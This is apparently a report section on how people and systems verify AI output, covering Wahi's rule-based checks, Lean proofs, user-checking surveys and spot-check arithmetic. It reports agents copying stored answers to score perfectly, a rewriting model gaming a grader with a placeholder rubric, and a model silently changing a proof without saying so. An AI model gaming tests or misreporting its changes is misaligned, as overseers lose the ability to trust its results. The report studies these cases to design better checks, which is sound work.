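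Wahi studied systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. He argues that fixed, rule-based checks should outrank the judge in such systems. The rules limit how much a rewrite can change, reject instructions to search through files, and confirm that the output still has the required format. A rewrite that breaks a rule is rejected, however highly the judge rates it. The judge still assesses the rewrites that pass for qualities that no rule covers, such as whether a new instruction is general or fits only one case.

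One of Wahi's checks uses a bad test item to detect copying. Agents that could read stored files scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract tasks by copying the expected answers, but only 68.1% without file access. One of the 47 reference answers treated a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a serious breach. No honest analysis would give that answer, so the perfect score exposed the copying. Wahi now deliberately includes an impossible item in each set.

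Across roughly 50 rounds of rewriting, the rules blocked or reversed 13 changes. This is modest evidence, because the test sets had only 9 to 100 cases and Wahi had no comparison group. Six of the 13 were reversals after the pass rate fell. On some of the sets, a judge model decides what passes, so these reversals still depended partly on the judge.

Fixed rules can also be wrong. In an early version of Wahi's system, a program gave code a default rating of 3 whenever it couldn't read the judge's output. The rewriting model then replaced the rubric with a placeholder, which made the judge's output unreadable, so every rating became 3. These ratings happened to be slightly closer to the human ones, with an average error of 0.92 points instead of 0.96, and the system kept the placeholder. Another rule rejected correct quotations from contracts because they left out standard wording.

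Rules make most sense for requirements that someone can state exactly, such as a file format or a forbidden action. Wahi has no rule for deciding which of two faults is worse. One judge failed an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon in a contract, even though the agent had flagged an illegal three-year term.

### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Tests cover only the cases someone tries, while a proof can cover every case. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from a few basic axioms and from results it has already checked. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is true given those axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof, and nobody has to follow the argument. The main technical risk is a bug in the kernel. Lean has had one, so it helps to run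 important proofs through a second, separately written checker.

Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the school method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> operations. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the smallest power that any method can approach. Decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound on ω to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, which means that doubling *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible methods.

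Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the written proof is 111 pages long, but the formal statement of the theorem is short and readable. The statement defines a program as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications whose outputs must equal the matrix product exactly. The exponent is the lowest growth rate such programs can achieve in their number of operations, and the theorem is that it equals 9/4 over every field (a number system such as the fractions or the real numbers). Someone who understands these definitions can confirm, without reading the proof, that they match what mathematicians mean by the exponent.

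The Lean proof and the work of other researchers cover different parts of the result:

| Claim | Checked in Lean | Re-proved by people |
|---|---|---|
| Methods can get as close as anyone likes to *n*<sup>2.25</sup> | Yes | Yes |
| No method without division can do better | Yes | Not yet |
| Allowing division doesn't help | No | Strassen proved this for infinite fields in 1973 |
| For every *n* from 2 up, at least *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions are necessary | No | Not yet |

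OpenAI had released the first part in October. Maier reports that Rafael Pass then found an independent proof, and that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam proved the result over every field. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also writes out an algorithm. The second part was new in November and depends much more on the Lean check. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how an outside group rebuilt the proof and ran it through two separately written checkers. Both checkers accepted the proof, which used only Lean's three standard axioms.

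The last row of the table shows why a reader should compare the formal statement with the written one. For 100-by-100 matrices, the paper's formula gives at least 15,812 multiplications or divisions. The Lean theorem concerns only growth rates, so it doesn't confirm that number.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is at least 3. If someone writes this in Lean using its natural numbers, which include 0, the statement is false because *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 satisfies the equation.

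That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made one in a version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is about writing even numbers as sums of two primes. The pair 3 and 3 should count for 20 only if 3 + 3 equals 20. His version instead checks that the sum minus the even number is 0, using subtraction that stops at zero. This makes 6 − 20 equal 0, so the pair 3 and 3 works for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the statement is true, but the statement has almost nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

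Honest mistakes of this kind were common until recently. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.2 agent translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations as well formed, but human reviewers found that at least 54 of these, or 27%, differed in meaning from the textbook statements. Giving the agent Lean's error messages made many more translations well formed, but nearly half of that gain came from translations with the wrong meaning.

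GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better. An older judge model rejected 54 of their well-formed translations, but a review by newer models found real errors in only four. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it judged some of its own work, though Zhang and colleagues had first tested the review against human verdicts. Textbook statements are also easier to translate than research results, whose definitions may not yet exist in Lean's main library.

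Checking those definitions can be a large job. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the main result at all. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that states only something else, such as an intermediate step. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the main result.

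A correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked for the same argument in Lean. The wrong proof factorised *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. The model used the right factors, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result.

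Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with its Lean proof. They found that in places the paper states a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves. They accept that Lean confirms the paper's theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Readers can therefore rely on the Lean proof for the theorem, but they should check any estimate they want to reuse from the paper.

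### Why few everyday tasks allow a proof

A proof needs an exact statement of what counts as correct, and the route finder has one. Someone could prove that, for every possible map, the program returns a route as short as any other. This would rule out the limit of 50 stretches without any testing. It would not show that the map is accurate, that a bridge is open today, or that the company wanted the shortest route rather than the quickest.

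For most software, writing the exact statement is now the hard part, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*. They describe how an Anthropic engineer used a couple of short prompts to have Opus 5.5 express one of the company's software packages in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. This is an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't prove that the package is correct, because the proofs are about a model of the code and a list of requirements, and the AI wrote both. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of verification, but the same gap between what is stated and what is intended appears in mathematics.

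Large proofs also take a lot of computing power to check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. According to the Xena post, an attempt to check it ran out of memory, and the blogger had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Most of what people ask language models for has no formal statement. The shop owner can't define a clear diagram in Lean, and nobody can prove from axioms who runs a city's bicycle-hire scheme. A computer can check that the scheme's income minus its costs equals the reported profit, but someone still has to find out whether the income figure is accurate.

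## Deciding how much to check, and what users do

Most people won't check every claim a model makes, so they have to choose which answers to check and how thoroughly. Surveys about these choices rely on what people report, and conversation logs capture only a small part of what they do.

### What people say they do

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they verify it selectively and 11% said they never do. Some who said they verify everything also admitted relying on the model's summaries without checking them. The survey may have raised the reported rates of checking, because it included an example of false output that shook some participants' trust.

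Other surveys suggest less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite one by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI output, and one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on output without verifying it. The 66% conflicts less with Ryser and colleagues' own result than it seems to, because 62% of their participants also leave some output unchecked. A US survey reported in National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* found that 17.4% of users always verify and about 12% rarely or never do. The surveys roughly agree on how many people hardly ever check, but they differ on how many say they always do, which is the more flattering answer.

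Some of the largest surveys don't measure whether users check output. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, has no question about checking, though it does show that people ask chatbots about things that matter, since 42% of chatbot users seek medical advice from them. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 46% of nearly 50,000 software developers distrust the accuracy of AI tools, but a developer who distrusts a tool may still use its code unchecked when a deadline is near.

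What people count as checking also matters. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 computer engineering students how they recognise false output. Of the 96 useful comments, 54% described an impression, such as an answer that seemed illogical or too general, and 46% described verification. Of the verification comments, 70% involved something other than the model, such as lecture slides, a book or a test run of the code. The other 30% involved going back to the same model to repeat the question, ask for a source or ask how confident it was, which may only repeat the mistake.

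Students report more checking when asked about particular assignments. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of those who used a model reported at least one method of checking, depending on the assignment, but the methods included simply reasoning through the output. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) found that the share of students who reported no checking rose by 25 percentage points, to 32.6%, when they worked in teams instead of alone. On the first team assignment, it was 61.4%. Perhaps each student assumed that a teammate would check.

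### What conversation logs show

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In the rest, they carried on without any visible objection.

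The share of answers that people check may be higher or lower than 29%. Someone who looks up a claim elsewhere, finds it correct and continues the conversation is counted as accepting it, so the logs miss much of the most useful checking. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though it involves no other source. Users also seem to have often had little to inspect. Although 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, only 1.33% included a written web address.

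People may check less when the output looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its Claude models from one week in January 2026. In the 12.3% that produced something like an app, a document or code, users gave more detailed instructions, but they were less likely than users in other conversations to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or point out missing context (by 5.2 points). Anthropic acknowledges that these users may have tested the product outside the conversation, or that facts may have mattered less for such tasks.

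None of these surveys and logs compares what the same people say with what they do. The safest conclusion is that most users check only some answers, and that the share they check is unknown.

### Passages and explanations as aids to checking

Software can make checking faster by showing the user the relevant evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested two such aids on 162 members of the US public. Each participant judged 15 answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

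| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Right verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Correct answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the two above them and the 30% share of wrong answers. They show why the groups' overall accuracy was so similar, with differences small enough to be due to chance. People who read explanations rejected very few correct answers but missed about 60% of the wrong ones, and because most answers were correct, the two effects largely cancelled out. Participants were about equally confident in all three groups, so those who missed the most errors did not feel they were doing worse.

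The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The experiment shows the danger of presenting a justification as an independent check. A model told to look for faults, or to argue both for and against the answer, might do less harm.

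For short answers, such as a location, the choice of aid made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations, and possibly more accurate than people with the three paragraphs. It makes sense to check single facts against passages and a summary against the whole document, since the summary's fault may involve something that three paragraphs don't contain. Professionals with a stake in the result might have been more careful than these participants.

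Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found no reliable gain in accuracy from showing users how uncertain the model is. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with the help of a model that was right on four of them. Participants could also open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

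Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. The diagram made them search the web and open links less, apparently because they relied on the percentages instead. The model was often overconfident when it was wrong, so the percentages were a poor substitute for a search.

### Who hands the checking to AI

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 22 people used several checking tools side by side. Participants read an article about the film industry and checked its claims against a table of 1,724 films. They could run an automatic AI check, question a chatbot, search the table or build their own charts. Nine mostly started with AI and confirmed the result by hand, six worked by hand first, and four used both at once.

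The researchers had planted six claims in the article and knew the right verdict on each. The participants' verdicts on these claims were correct in 60 of 79 cases (76%), and the automatic check was correct in 56 (71%).

| Planted claims | Verdicts | Automatic check right | Participants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle from the table | 5 | 0 | 3 |

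Both did well on true claims and badly on misleading ones. Most of the mistakes were on one claim, which used the fact that dramas had the highest average rating to conclude that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories. The rating was correct, so looking it up was not enough to catch the faulty inference. Participants rated their confidence at 6.35 out of 7 on average.

Thinh and colleagues report that people who were less comfortable with data were more willing to let AI make the judgment, while data professionals kept control. One participant found making charts too demanding and relied on AI tools despite trusting them less. People who are least able to catch an AI's mistakes may plausibly depend on it most, but this evidence is weak. It comes from a few people, and the paper names three professionals as avoiding AI but also lists one of them among those who started with it. Nearly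 all the participants were used to both AI and charts, so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle with either.

### When a check is worth its cost

One of Ryser and colleagues' participants described checking more when a wrong answer would do more harm, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical. This is close to a sensible rule, which is to check when

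$$p\times L\times R>c$$

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *R* is the chance that the check would catch the error, and *c* is the cost of checking. If the check might lead the user to reject a correct answer, *c* should include the expected loss from that mistake.

Consider two questions on which the model has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a user who values an hour at £20:

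| | Is the café open on Sunday? | How much notice must a tenant give? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the answer is wrong | £5 (a wasted 15-minute trip) | £1,000 (an extra month's rent) |
| Chance that a check catches the error | 90% | 90% |
| Expected saving from checking | 23p | £45 |
| Cost of checking | 67p (2 minutes) | £5 (15 minutes) |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

The user doesn't need to know *p* precisely. Checking the café's hours is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above about 15%, while checking the notice period is worthwhile above about 0.6%.

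The same rule shows when to stop checking. If the tenant checks the notice period and finds nothing wrong, the chance of an error falls to about 0.5%. A second, equally good check would then save less than £5 on average, slightly less than it costs. It would save even less if it relied on the same web page, because it would probably miss the same error.

An error that is noticed quickly has a smaller *L*. If a program crashes the first time someone runs it, the user may lose a minute, whereas a wrong tax figure may go unnoticed for a year. *p* is higher when an answer looks strange, but it isn't necessarily low when the answer looks fine, since a language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

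In *PA-User*, Zerhoudi (2026) simulated 200 users who weigh their trust in a source, the stakes and their limited attention before accepting, verifying or discarding an answer. They verified 34.5% of the answers, and a measure of their losses on high-stakes questions was 29% lower than when they accepted every answer. This shows that selective checking can help under the simulation's assumptions, including that a check gives the right verdict 80% of the time, but it is not evidence of how real people behave.

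### Spot checks

For a long report, a user can estimate *p* by checking a random sample of claims. At five minutes per claim, checking all 400 claims in the market report takes 33 hours, while checking a sample of 60 takes five hours.

Suppose the 60 checks turn up no errors. If a share *w* of all claims were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be about (1 − *w*)<sup>60</sup>. This falls to 5% when *w* is 4.9%, so the user can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the claims are wrong, which could still mean nearly 20 wrong claims in the report.

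The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error in the sample. If the checker finds only a share *R* of them, the limit after *n* clean checks is

$$w=\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{R}\approx\frac{3}{nR}$$

| Claims checked, no errors found | Limit if the checker finds every error | Limit if the checker finds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.3% |
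| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

With 60% recall, 60 clean checks therefore indicate only that the error rate is below about 8%. Recall this low is realistic, as the experts in *DeepFact* showed when they worked alone. Known-answer checks can measure a particular checker's recall. The table applies to a very long text or a steady stream of similar work. In a report with only 400 claims, the limits are somewhat lower because the sample covers a good part of the claims.

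To estimate how many claims are wrong, the user should number them and let a computer pick which ones to check at random. Checking the claims that look doubtful is a good way to find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of the total. Checking six whole pages is also less reliable than checking 60 claims picked separately, because errors often come in groups.

If the sample contains errors, the error rate can help the user decide whether to check the rest. Suppose the user finds three errors in 60 claims, a rate of 5%. Suppose also that a wrong claim takes two hours to correct later and a check catches 60% of errors. Checking another claim then saves 3.6 minutes on average and takes five, so it isn't worthwhile. But with only 60 claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, and at 14% each check would save 10 minutes. The user could check another 60 before deciding. If each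 wrong claim took a full working day to correct, checking the rest would be worthwhile even at 5%.

### When sampling is unsafe

A low error rate is not enough when a single error can ruin the whole document. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin mention, a court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fictitious legal authorities generated by an AI system. Suppose a filing cites 30 cases, one of which doesn't exist. A lawyer who looks up ten of them at random has a two-in-three chance of missing the fake one. Looking up all 30 might take an hour and a half, which is a small burden compared with a sanction.

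The same applies to a table of drug doses, a list of bank details for payments, or a proof in which each step depends on the one before. If 1% of claims are wrong, the chance that 340 unchecked claims include at least one error is about 97%. To be 95% sure that all 340 were right, the user would need an error rate below about 0.015%. Showing this from a sample would take about 20,000 checks without an error, far more than there are claims in the report.

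In such cases the user has to check everything, and a single pass may not be enough. A checker who finds 60% of errors misses 40%. A second, equally good checker working separately would reduce that to 16%, but only if the two tend to miss different errors.

### Users who lack the knowledge to check

For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, an AI system interviewed 129 people who had signed up for courses on using AI. About half described checking the output against something outside the conversation, such as documents, tests or another person. The obstacle to judging the output that they named most often was a lack of expertise. Anthropic had expected a lack of time. These were mostly experienced, motivated users, so a lack of expertise is probably at least as common an obstacle among others.

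Lack of knowledge lowers *R* in the decision rule. If the tenant can barely follow the law on notice periods and so would recognise a wrong answer only 10% of the time, 15 minutes of reading saves £5 on average and costs £5, leaving no net benefit. An adviser who catches 95% of errors would save £47.50 on average and charge £30. For someone who can't judge the answer, paying for one good check can be better value than doing several free ones.

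Checking takes even less work if one expert checks material that many people will use. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) use the term "judgement burden" for the work of separating good AI output from bad, and argue that it falls hardest on weaker students, who have the least knowledge to draw on. They studied a first-year economics course in which a lecturer used AI to make podcasts, lists of questions and study guides from the course documents. A tutor whom the students knew corrected these materials before release, and they carried a label with the tutor's name that identified them as AI-generated and verified.

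Producing and checking the material took about 2.5 hours over five weeks, or 1.8 minutes for each of the 85 students. If every student had spent 2.5 hours checking it, they would have spent more than 200 hours in total and probably caught fewer errors.

Only the second half of the course had this material, so Dang and Nguyen compared exam marks in both halves with those of the previous year's students. In the half with the material, the number of students scoring below 60% fell from 20 to 9. In the other half, it rose from 6 to 16. Relative to the change in the other half, the share below 60% fell by 24.7 percentage points. The average advantage was 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three quarters of it came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students.

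This is encouraging, but much of the effect comes from the half without the material, where the average mark fell by 1.6, while the average in the half with it rose by only 0.7. Students may have moved revision time from one half to the other. Nobody received the same material unchecked, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the checking rather than from having extra podcasts and practice questions.

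In interviews and feedback from 36 students, several said they had expected mistakes but relaxed when they saw from the label that a tutor they knew had checked the material. One said the label prompted deeper questions. The name of a checker they didn't know might not have had the same effect.

A named expert can still miss errors, and students who trust the label may stop looking for them. The risk grows if AI-generated material increases faster than the time available to check it, because the checking can become careless while the label stays the same. Dang and Nguyen recommend recording what was checked, by whom and when. Including some drafts whose errors are already known would also show how many mistakes the tutor misses.
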